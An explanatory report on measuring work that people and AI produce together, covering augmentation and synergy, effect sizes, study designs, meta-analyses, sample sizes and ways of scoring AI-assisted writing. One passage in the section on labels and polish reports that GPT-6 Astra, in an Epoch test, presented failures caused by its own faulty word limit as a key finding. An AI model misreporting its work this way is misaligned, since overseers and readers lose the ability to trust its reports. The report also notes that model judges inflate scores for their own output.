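# Measuring the quality of work that people and AI produce together

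## What joint work is and how its results are counted

Joint work is a text, program, analysis or decision that a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contributed to. Today the AI is usually a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and follow written instructions. Many older experiments used narrower systems that sort images or documents into categories. Measuring joint work means finding out how good the result is and whether the person or the AI would have done as well alone.

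Most published scores for AI systems measure the system working alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, note that machine learning researchers usually treat a problem as solved once a system beats a human baseline by itself. They would keep such tests, but they argue that testing people and AI together measures something different, namely how much more someone can achieve with the system than without it.

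Much of the research concerns co-writing, programming and joint analysis. In co-writing, an AI might draft a summary of a long post for a person to edit. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many experiments, describes a test of this arrangement. The edited summaries averaged 5.5 out of 7 for quality, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves and 4.7 for the AI's unedited drafts. The roles can also be reversed, so that the person writes and the AI comments.

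In programming, a developer asks an assistant for a change to a codebase, then reads, tests and corrects what comes back. The time spent matters as well as the code. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in a trial, 16 experienced developers who knew their codebases well were 19% slower when they used the AI tools of early 2025.

Joint analysis covers diagnosis, forecasting and work with data, where the product is a conclusion. In one experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis, physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and gave feedback on particular features, and the AI then produced an assessment. These assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI without their feedback.

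### Three scores and two differences

Each of these cases uses up to three scores. The human-alone score is what people achieve on the task without AI, the AI-alone score is what the AI achieves without a person, and the joint score is what they achieve together. Augmentation is the joint score minus the human-alone score. Synergy is the joint score minus the better of the other two.

An experiment on fake hotel reviews shows how augmentation and synergy differ. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked online workers to read 30 reviews each and decide which ones came from real guests. According to the 2024 meta-analysis, people alone got 55% right, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Augmentation is +14 points (compared with people alone) and synergy is −4 (compared with the AI alone). The AI helped people a good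 deal, but anyone who wanted only the most accurate labels would have done better to use the AI's answers alone.

The same researchers ran the same experiment with photographs of birds. People alone scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and the pair scored 90%. Augmentation and synergy are both +9 here because people alone outscored the AI. In general, synergy equals augmentation minus any lead the AI has over the person. For the hotel reviews that lead was 18 points, so augmentation was +14 but synergy was -4.

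| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Joint | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (% correct) | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Bird photographs (% correct) | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |
| Therapists' assessments (% correct) | 75 | 87 | 93 | +18 | +6 |
| Edited summaries (out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The "AI" in the hotel and bird experiments was a mock-up. The researchers scripted its answers so that 22 of every 30 were right, but told participants that it was 90% accurate. One group saw only the AI's answers, while another also saw warnings about the kinds of item it often got wrong. The 69% appears to belong to the group with warnings, because Cabrera and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true gains that fits the data) of 6 to 22 points for that group, and its midpoint is 14. Without the warnings, the AI's answers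 did not raise accuracy on the reviews by a statistically significant amount, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. For the birds, the interval for the group with warnings runs from 0 to 16 points, so the evidence that the pair beat the people alone is weak.

Not all authors use these terms the same way. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports a "synergy" of 16 points for one language model and 24 for another, but those figures are gains over the person alone, which this report calls augmentation. Many experiments cannot show synergy because they didn't test the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated successor to the 2024 meta-analysis, collected 1,955 comparisons of people with and without AI, of which only 171 included a score for the AI alone. In both meta-analyses, human-AI pairs did better on average than the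 person alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

### Effect sizes

A gain of 14 percentage points, a loss of 0.3 on a seven-point scale and a saving of ten minutes cannot be combined directly because they are in different units. To pool them, researchers convert each one into an effect size, which is the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average).

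Suppose people alone average 60 on a test and people with AI average 66. If the standard deviation is 12, the difference is half a standard deviation, so the effect size is 0.5. If scores are more tightly bunched and the standard deviation is 6, the same six points give an effect size of 1. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Both meta-analyses use a version called Hedges' *g*, which corrects for the tendency of small samples to make effects look slightly too big. Where a lower number is better, as with errors or minutes, the analysts flip the sign so that a positive *g* always means the pair did better.

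Vaccaro and colleagues caution in the 2026 paper that putting gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality on a common scale does not make them equally valuable to someone making a decision. An effect size of 0.5 could mean a few minutes saved or many fewer wrong diagnoses, so it helps to see the raw figures as well.

### Who gets compared with whom

People who choose to use an AI assistant may be keener, younger, more hurried or less sure of themselves than those who don't, and any of these differences could affect the quality of their work. A randomised comparison deals with this by assigning people at random to work with or without the AI. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, so the AI is the most likely explanation for a difference between them. Cabrera and colleagues randomly assigned 225 people to nine groups, one for each combination of three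 tasks and three conditions. Each group had 25 people, few enough for chance differences between groups to matter, which is one reason for the wide intervals.

They used a between-person design, in which some people worked with the AI and others without it. In a within-person design, each participant does both. This removes differences in ability between people from the comparison, so a smaller sample can detect the same gain. Unlike two group averages, it also shows which answers changed.

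*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used both designs. Participants answered 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. Some participants answered each question alone before opening the chat, and others went straight to the AI. After talking to the AI, the answer-first group corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones.

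Answering before using the AI may change how people then use it, because they have already thought about the problem and may feel committed to an answer. With GPT-4o this made little difference, and the two groups' accuracy was within three points in every set of questions. With Llama the answer-first group did better in all five sets, by two to six points. The order of phases can also affect results, since people learn or tire as they go. The AI phase in ChatBench always came after a solo phase, so Riedl and Weidmann, who re-analysed the data, used a second round of solo answers to check for learning and fatigue, and found that their main results held.

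Effect sizes from the two designs may not be comparable either, because a within-person study can divide the average gain by the spread of individual gains instead of the spread of scores. If each person's two scores correlate at 0.8, the spread of gains is about 63% of the spread of scores, so an effect of 0.5 becomes 0.79 with no change in anybody's work. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, suggests that a measure that accounts for this correlation is the best summary when the question is about change within individuals. When researchers pool studies of both kinds, it matters that they use the same kind of spread for every effect size.

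### Why the AI's own score is not enough

The hotel and bird experiments suggest that joint performance can't be inferred from testing the AI alone, although that would be much cheaper. The mock AI was designed to be 73% accurate in both experiments, but the joint scores were 69% for hotels and 90% for birds. In a third task, labelling satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time unaided, and the AI made no significant difference.

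ChatBench tests this more strictly because it scores people alone, AI alone, and the two together on the same questions. Across questions, the correlation between AI-alone and joint accuracy was only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, even allowing for noise, if the joint answers had simply reproduced the AI's. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but its lead shrank to nine or five points, depending on the study design, when people used them.

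This is partly because people choose what to ask. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which a person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o, working alone, had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. In 43% of the conversations the model gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. In these cases the person had often asked a related but different question or left out a number that the problem needed. In the other 36%, the model gave the right answer but the person submitted a different one because they misread it, distrusted it or weren't paying attention.

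The experiment probably overstates how often people garble a question, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting. They argue that a real question usually starts in someone's head, with no text to paste. That seems fair for everyday queries, but less so for a programmer with an error message on the screen.

People also accept bad answers from an AI. In the bird experiment, participants could tell two similar kinds of woodpecker apart fairly well on their own, but those who saw the AI's mostly wrong labels without a warning did significantly worse. In other cases, people improve on the AI's results. People working with GPT-4o correctly answered some questions that it almost never got right alone. In about half of those conversations, the model itself produced the correct answer because of how the person asked.

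An AI's solo score also depends on how it is allowed to answer. On the elementary mathematics questions, GPT-4o scored 74% when it had to reply with one letter and 99% when it could write out its reasoning. People alone scored 78%, and people who used GPT-4o from the start scored 92%. Synergy on those questions is therefore +14 points using GPT-4o's first score and −7 using its second.

Both ChatBench models are now old, and stronger models may need less help, but that does not make them good partners. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) covers 19 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. All of them passed most of the tasks alone, but their scores fell by 20 to 47 points when a teammate created a problem. The teammates were also language models, so it is unclear how far the result applies to human teammates.

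### What a measurement has to answer

A joint score is only a start. Kulveit and colleagues would also record what happens to the person, including learning, mental effort and appropriate reliance on the AI, and how well the two communicate and recover from mistakes. Anyone who sets out to measure joint work therefore has a series of questions to answer:

1. What should the joint work be compared with: the person alone, the AI alone, or some other way of doing the job?
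2. What makes a text written with AI good, and who is to judge it?
3. How should one score software, where speed, correctness and later upkeep may point in different directions?
4. How should one score a diagnosis, a forecast or a data analysis, especially when the right answer is unknown or arrives late?
5. How much of the result is due to the person's skill, and how much to the assistant's?
6. Who contributed what to a single document?
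7. Did the AI's suggestions pull the result toward them, whether or not they were right?
8. Do people know how good their AI-assisted work is?
9. What can they still do when the AI is gone?
10. How can a developer or a buyer judge an assistant by the work people do with it?

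## Choosing what to compare the joint work with

The right comparison depends on the decision someone has to make. A hospital that will keep its doctors in any case wants to know whether an AI helps them, so it should compare doctors who have the AI with doctors who don't. A publisher deciding whether a machine translation still needs a human editor should also evaluate the unedited translation. A school choosing between two tutoring products may only need to compare the two.

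| Comparison | What it shows | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Whether the AI helps people | Whether the AI would do better by itself | A group who must work without AI |
| AI alone | Whether the person adds anything | Whether the person would do better alone | Little computing, but someone must write the prompt |
| Person alone and AI alone | Whether the pair beats the better of the two | Whether another assistant would do better | Both of the above |
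| A second assistant | Which assistant people do better with | Whether either is better than none | Another group, usually a large one |

### People working alone

Studies with people take weeks to months for ethics review, experiments and interpretation, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). It has also become harder to keep a human-alone group free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI systems can do in chemistry and biology, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants can use commercial assistants outside study hours. If this AI helps the control group, the study will underestimate the gain from AI. Some researchers limit the control group to the online resources of 2023, which gives a cleaner contrast but compares the AI with a way of working that people no longer use.

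According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), participants who know they have been assigned to work without AI may become discouraged and try less, which makes the AI seem more helpful than it is. Others may work harder to prove that they can keep up, which makes it seem less helpful. The two groups should also differ only in their access to AI. If the AI group also gets a structured workflow, researchers can't tell whether the AI or the workflow helped.

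People in the human-only group can still use tools. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), that group managed stock with recommendations from a conventional optimisation algorithm, and the joint group had the same algorithm plus a language model. The joint group scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the human-only and AI-only conditions, a gain of about 10% that would very rarely occur by chance. If the human-only group had worked without the algorithm, the algorithm's benefit might have been attributed to the language model.

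Outperforming a person working alone is a low standard for joint work. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee for the 2024 meta-analysis remarked that Google, Word and Photoshop would meet it too. The researchers had called such gains "weak synergy" and renamed them "augmentation" at the referee's suggestion.

People working without AI can still be the comparison that matters. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) describes a video-labelling job that was too high-stakes to leave to an AI, so the main comparison was with people labelling by hand. They were slower than both AI-assisted groups, and their labels were worse.

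### The AI alone, or a second assistant

Without an AI-alone score, researchers can't tell whether the person made the result worse. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, made this point about research on AI explanations. Many studies had reported that explanations improved joint performance, but the AI alone was significantly more accurate than both the person alone and the pair, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often. In the paper's own experiment, with 1,626 people on three tasks, the pairs did better than either partner alone in every condition. Adding explanations was not significantly better than just showing people how confident the AI was.

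Riedl and Weidmann later re-analysed these data question by question. Almost all of the gain came from people following the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it. The pair's advantage therefore depended on how often the AI was right. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, the advantage over the better partner remained for two tasks but not for the third, which used questions from a law school admission test.

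Comparing two assistants suits a buyer who has already decided to get one. However, the difference between them may be small and so hard to detect. Riedl and Weidmann had data from 667 people, yet the uncertainty ranges for the gains with Llama and with GPT-4o overlapped. A supplier may also update a commercial assistant during the study without telling anyone.

### What two meta-analyses found

For the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported all three scores. Most of the systems were older kinds of AI.

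*AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 successor, covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers under rules that Vaccaro and colleagues registered in advance. The agents started from 1,759 records, followed citations to reach 15,495, and kept 420 papers. Papers could be included without an AI-alone score, so few of them count towards the estimate of synergy.

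| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Effects used for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation, *g* (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effects used for synergy | 370 | 171, from 54 experiments |
| Synergy, *g* (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

One experiment often yields several effects, for instance when it has two AI groups and one control group. Both analyses use a three-level statistical model that groups effects by experiment, so that an experiment with ten measures doesn't count as ten independent experiments.

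The best predictor of synergy in the 2024 data was who did better alone. Synergy averaged 0.46 where people outperformed the AI and −0.54 where the AI outperformed people. This is partly arithmetic, since someone who follows a stronger AI only some of the time will tend to score between their own level and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that people who are better at a task may be better at judging when to trust the AI, which matters because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Augmentation follows the opposite pattern, since in both analyses people gained more from an AI that was better than they were.

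Synergy also varied by kind of task. In 2024, it averaged −0.27 for decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for creation tasks such as writing. The average for creation tasks comes from only 34 effects and could be zero, but the difference between the two averages was statistically significant. In the 2026 data, the AI outperformed people on decisions and did about as well as they did on creation tasks. The difference in synergy may therefore partly reflect who was better to begin with.

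Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task, too few to say much. In the 2026 analysis, which had more evidence, dividing the work was associated with higher augmentation and higher synergy. Explanations made no significant difference in 2024 but were associated with higher augmentation in 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the 2026 patterns as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because features such as task and type of participant overlap.

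Neither average is a good forecast for a particular workplace, because more than 90% of the variation between results, in both analyses and for both measures, reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger augmentation, which could mean that journals are less likely to publish disappointing results. Removing eight outliers from the 54 experiments shrinks the 2026 synergy estimate from −0.35 to −0.20, though it stays clearly negative.

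The automation has been checked only lightly. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second AI agent, built on a model from a different company, re-examined another 30 per stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

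*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Participants typically answered about 30 questions in one session, with no practice, and were never told whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. When the AI explained its answers, synergy averaged 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

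The argument is plausible, since nobody can learn when to trust an AI without finding out when it is wrong, but the evidence is thin. Both positive averages could be zero, the 0.30 comes from only 24 effects, and no study assigned feedback at random. A researcher can allow for the problem by letting the joint group practice and scoring the later questions separately.

### Is "better than both" the right standard?

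In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object to using synergy as the gold standard, partly because nobody can calculate it until the correct answers are known. A doctor treating a patient therefore can't use it to tell whether she, the AI or the two together will do best on that case.

That is true of any accuracy score. Results from similar past cases can still guide the choice, but those results go out of date when the AI or its users change. Ferrario and colleagues would keep synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside factors such as staff training, monitoring and results for different groups of patients.

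They also note that synergy is purely relative. A pair that does poor work can still show synergy if it does slightly better than either partner alone, while no pair can beat a perfect AI. Synergy also doesn't measure the time and effort a gain takes. Reporting the raw scores and the hours worked alongside synergy addresses much of these problems.

Rare, serious errors are harder to handle. Another of the journal's referees argued that people stay involved in radiology and bail decisions mainly to catch such errors, which hardly affect an average. Vaccaro and colleagues responded by recommending scores that weight errors by how serious they are. Suppose that in 1,000 scans an AI misses five tumours and raises 15 false alarms, while a radiologist using the AI misses one tumour and raises 29 false alarms. The AI alone is more accurate, at 98% to the pair's 97%. But if one missed tumour is as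 bad as 50 false alarms, the AI's mistakes are as bad as 265 false alarms and the pair's are as bad as 79.

An average can also hide the cases where a pair does well. One formal definition, which *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes, averages over all types of case before picking the better partner. In this invented example, half the cases are unusual and half are routine:

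| Cases | Person alone | AI alone | Joint | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 70% | 65% | 80% | +10 |
| Routine | 60% | 95% | 75% | −20 |
| All | 65% | 80% | 77.5% | −2.5 |

An employer who looked only at the overall figures would use the AI alone and get 80%. Giving the unusual cases to the pair and the routine ones to the AI would raise that to 87.5%. Similarly, in real data, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that pairs beat the more accurate partner by 4.6 points on questions that both partners would probably have got wrong alone. But researchers should choose the types of case in advance, because anyone who tries enough subgroups will find one where the pair wins by luck.

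It helps to record the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer for every case. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts cases into eight patterns according to which of the three answers were right. A pair beats the AI only if it corrects more of the AI's answers than it spoils. For example, if the AI gets 80 cases out of 100 right, and the pair corrects 12 of its mistakes but spoils 7 of its right answers, the joint score is 85. To beat the person as well, the pair must also correct more of the person's first answers than it spoils.

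To achieve synergy, people need some sign of which cases to trust the AI on, and knowing that it is right 80% of the time is not enough. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found a "dominance trap", in which people may stop correcting an AI that is much stronger than they are and so lose the chance of synergy.

The AI-alone score depends on the prompt, which somebody has to write. On the ChatBench mathematics questions, letting the model write out its reasoning was enough to turn positive synergy into negative. A researcher's carefully tested prompt also contains human work that an ordinary user may not do. A sensible default is to give the AI the same instructions as the participants, settle the prompt before collecting data, and report how much the score changes with other reasonable prompts. An employer thinking of automating a job should test prompts that its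 own staff would write, and count the time spent writing them.

Comparing the joint work with the higher of the person's and the AI's measured scores makes the standard slightly too high. If the person and the AI would each average 70 in the long run, but chance typically moves each measured score by three points, the higher score will average almost 72. Larger samples reduce the problem, as does using a separate pilot study to decide which partner is better.

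### Order and choice of tasks

When the same people work both with and without AI, researchers have to decide the order. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), a study of a visual aid for negotiation, put the unaided phase first for everyone, on the grounds that people can't forget strategic insights once a tool has shown them. With this order, practice or tiredness can distort the comparison, though Riedl and Weidmann's check suggests that in ChatBench it only slightly understated the AI's benefit.

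Starting with the AI can also distort the comparison, by making the AI's benefit look too large. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people did worse by themselves after an AI had helped them and was then taken away, so a solo score taken at that point would be too low. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), participants looking for phishing emails did the two phases in random order, which let the researchers check for such effects. For the harder task of detecting network intrusions, everyone followed the same order because the researchers worried about fatigue.

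Another solution is to add a group that works alone both times. If people score 60 alone and then 70 with the AI, while the added group goes from 60 to 64, practice accounts for about four of the ten points and the AI for about six.

Fixed tasks make these comparisons easier because everyone answers the same questions and the AI can attempt them too. But the researchers' choice of tasks can determine the result. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the tasks in their 2024 analysis may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. If a coding assistant is bad at the kind of problem tested, a finding of no benefit is weak evidence about its value on other problems.

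Self-chosen tasks are more realistic, but people tend to use AI where they expect it to help, so comparing their AI-assisted tasks with the rest would be misleading. Researchers can avoid this bias by asking participants to list their upcoming tasks and then randomly choosing which ones they do with AI. Participants have to accept the random assignment, and some software developers have refused to work without AI. It is also hard to measure how well AI would do these tasks alone, because it can't attempt a task that nobody has written down.

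### How many people?

Suppose a researcher expects an AI to improve scores by half a standard deviation (*g* = 0.5), about the average augmentation in the 2026 meta-analysis. Half the participants will work with the AI and half without. By convention, the researcher accepts a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The approximate number of people in each group is:

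n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ g²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Their sum squared is 7.84, doubling that gives 15.68, and dividing by 0.25 gives 62.7. Correcting for having to estimate the standard deviation raises this to 64 people per group, or 128 in all. *Accuracy when inferential statistics are used as measurement tools* gives the same figure, along with 393 per group for an effect of 0.2 and 26 for an effect of 0.8. The hotel and bird experiments, with 25 people per group, could therefore reliably detect only large effects.

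A within-person design needs only 34 people to detect the same gain if people's scores with and without AI correlate at 0.5, and about 15 if they correlate at 0.8. Even so, Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, recommends planning for an effect of 0.4, which takes just over 50 people in a simple within-person comparison.

Detecting smaller or more complex effects takes many more participants. If two assistants differ by only 0.2 standard deviations, a between-person comparison needs almost 800 people. Testing whether the AI helps beginners by half a standard deviation more than it helps experts takes around 500, because the researcher has to compare two differences, each with its own uncertainty. To show synergy, the joint work must beat both the person alone and the AI alone, so researchers should base the sample size on the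 smaller of the two expected gains. The number of test items also matters. In the 2024 meta-analysis, some studies estimated accuracy from 500 images and others from 15, and adding participants can't make 15 images more representative.

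## Scoring text written with AI

A story, a report or a cover letter has no answer key, so somebody has to read it and judge it. The score will depend on who reads the text, what the researcher asks them, and what they know about how the writer worked. It is best to settle all three before collecting any texts.

### Rubrics, comparisons and blind readers

One method is a rubric, a list of qualities with a scale for each. For *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 people to rate 427 versions of short stories written by people, by AI agents, or by both together. Each story got four ratings. The raters scored, on a seven-point scale, how well the story answered the writing prompt, how coherent, varied, original and detailed it was, and how good and how creative it was overall.

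Li and colleagues used overall creativity as their main score, following a tradition in creativity research of treating it as a single judgement rather than a sum of parts. The narrower questions help explain that judgement. They come from a test for experts reading professionally edited stories of 1,000 words or more, which Li and colleagues simplified because very short stories lack some of the features it covers.

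The raters didn't know which stories involved AI, only that any story might be by a person or by an AI. No rater saw two versions of the same story, and raters had to spend at least 45 seconds on each story.

A rubric for a workplace document can include the employer's own requirements. The research group Epoch AI graded AI systems, working alone, against the standards it sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work at that level. A document can score well on average and still have one fault that makes it unacceptable, so it helps to ask raters whether they would accept it as it stands.

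The main alternative to a rubric is pairwise choice, in which a reader sees two texts written to the same brief and picks the better one. Readers don't have to agree on what "five out of seven" means, and they can often notice differences too small to change a rating. The better text may still be bad, so the researcher can include a text of known quality among the comparisons, such as one that a client has already accepted. The researcher should also randomise which text comes first, in case readers tend to favour the first one.

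Two readers may disagree because the question is vague, because one of them is careless, or because their tastes differ. Having both judge some of the same texts shows how much they disagree. Suppose two readers each judge the same 100 pairs and make the same choice in 70. If both had tossed coins, they would have agreed about 50 times. A common statistic called kappa divides their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, here (70 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.4.

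Averaging several readers' ratings partly compensates for their disagreement. If individual readers' ratings correlate at only 0.3, the average of four readers will correlate at about 0.63 with the average of another four. Some disagreement about fiction is expected, and training readers until they all agree could remove real differences in taste. But disagreement about whether a safety notice includes a required warning suggests a problem with the rubric or the readers.

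When a text has a practical purpose, researchers can test whether it achieves it. They can ask readers of a medicine leaflet questions about the dose, or ask readers of a briefing to choose between options, one of which the evidence clearly favours. For a persuasive letter, they can randomly assign people to read different versions and compare their opinions, but they should check the facts separately, since a misleading letter may persuade more people. Each of these tests needs several texts from each condition, because a single text may not be typical.

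### From votes to a win rate

Suppose a researcher has 100 briefs. For each one, one person writes a text alone and another writes a text with an AI. A different blind reader judges each pair and has to pick a winner. The AI-assisted text wins 62 times, so its win rate is 62%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

The 95% interval runs from 52% to 72%, about two standard errors either side of the 62% win rate. A win rate of 50% would mean that readers had no preference, and the whole interval is above that, so readers probably did prefer the AI-assisted texts. If perceived quality follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a 62% win rate corresponds to an effect size of roughly 0.43.

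Now suppose there were only 20 briefs, with five readers judging each pair. There are still 100 votes, and 62 still favour the AI-assisted texts, but readers of the same pair tend to agree, so each extra vote adds less information. If votes on the same pair correlate at 0.3, the 100 votes are worth about as much as 45 independent ones:

100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 45

The interval is then 48% to 76%, which includes 50%. With a fixed budget for reading, collecting more texts is usually better than getting more opinions on each one.

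Scoring also requires a rule for ties. The simplest is to count each as half a win. The Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents on freelance projects, counts a tie as a full success because it measures how often the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects. That figure can't be compared directly with a win rate that counts ties as half a win.

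### Labels, polish and model judges

Readers who know that an AI helped with a text may mark it down because they dislike AI or assume the writer made less effort. Hiding the AI's involvement from them prevents this, as long as the text contains no obvious signs of it, such as a leftover "Here is your revised draft". Researchers may also want to measure the effect of disclosure, for example if a publisher plans to disclose AI use. They can show identical texts to two random groups and tell only one of them about the AI. The difference in scores is the effect of disclosure, and it should be reported separately from the quality of the writing.

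Blinding doesn't stop readers from being impressed by fluent prose that has little substance. AI assistance makes this more likely, because it can improve the wording of a weak argument without improving the argument. The hidden fault can be serious. In one of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who judged only the write-up could easily have missed the mistake.

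Researchers can ask one group of raters to check the claims and reasoning and another to judge the prose. They can also have an editor standardize the grammar and layout of every text before anyone scores the content. In the story experiment, longer stories tended to get higher creativity ratings, with a correlation of 0.18, so Li and colleagues adjusted the scores for word count. This adjustment makes sense for stories, but if an AI helps someone cover more material in a report, correcting for length could remove part of the benefit.

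Human readers are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model to score text instead. However, models tend to favour their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

It isn't clear why models favour their own output. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that this output is sometimes better, but that models still favour their own judgements, and those of related models, after researchers account for quality. A model may prefer what is familiar, or it may favour a certain style in any text, and so both write that way and score it highly. The explanation matters because using a judge from another company should help if models favour their own family, but will help less if most models favour similar styles.

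For joint work, this bias distorts augmentation and synergy in opposite directions. Suppose the true scores are 60 for people alone, 64 for the AI alone and 66 for the two together. A model judge adds ten points to text written entirely by AI and five to text written half by AI:

| | Human alone | AI alone | Joint | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 60 | 64 | 66 | +6 | +2 |
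| Model judge's scores | 60 | 74 | 71 | +11 | −3 |

The judge nearly doubles the apparent benefit of giving people the AI and makes it look as if the AI would do better alone.

Anyone using a model judge should therefore have people score a random sample of texts from each condition, then check whether the gap between the judge's scores and people's scores is the same in every condition. Overall agreement can be high even when the judge scores AI-assisted texts too high as a group, because it may still rank texts sensibly within each condition.

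### Variety across a collection

Suppose an AI suggests the same clever twist to 50 writers, and all of them use it. Someone who reads one of the stories may find it original, but an editor who reads all 50 will not. Scoring texts one at a time can't detect this, because the problem is how similar they are to each other. That similarity matters a great deal for an anthology or a brainstorming session, but hardly at all for fire extinguisher instructions.

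Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an early experiment on stories. According to Li and colleagues' summary, readers rated individual stories as more creative when the writers had story ideas from an AI, but those stories were more like one another.

Researchers usually measure the variety in a group of texts with embeddings. A separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meaning or style get similar lists. A formula then compares two lists to calculate the similarity between the two texts. Each text's score is its average similarity to all the others in its group. In a group of three stories, if A has a similarity of 0.8 to B and 0.5 to C, A's score is 0.65. The average of all the texts' scores is the group's similarity, and one minus that average measures its variety.

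*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and let people use it however they liked. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group had the AI. Jo and Raghavan compared the texts using seven embedding models, since there is no agreed best one. Across both trials, AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unassisted ones in 19 of 28 comparisons.

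The story writers had planned their stories before they got access to the AI. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment the AI supplied ideas, but here it could reduce variety even when people started with their own ideas.

People undid much of the sameness. Most asked the AI for at least one complete draft, and the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts were. Many of the AI's stories began with "I woke up", for example. In the final texts, measures based on shared words and phrases showed almost no difference between assisted and unassisted stories. Most of the embeddings still showed one, so counting repeated phrases alone would have missed the AI's effect on variety.

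Jo and Raghavan also offered half the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality. Among people with the AI, the originality bonus made the camera pitches significantly more varied on six of the seven embeddings but modestly lowered their technical quality. The stories showed no significant effect, though there were only 50 writers in each group. Even with the bonus, people using the AI wrote less varied text than people writing alone. A laboratory study that pays a flat fee may therefore overstate the loss of variety in a competitive market, where writers have a reason to stand out.

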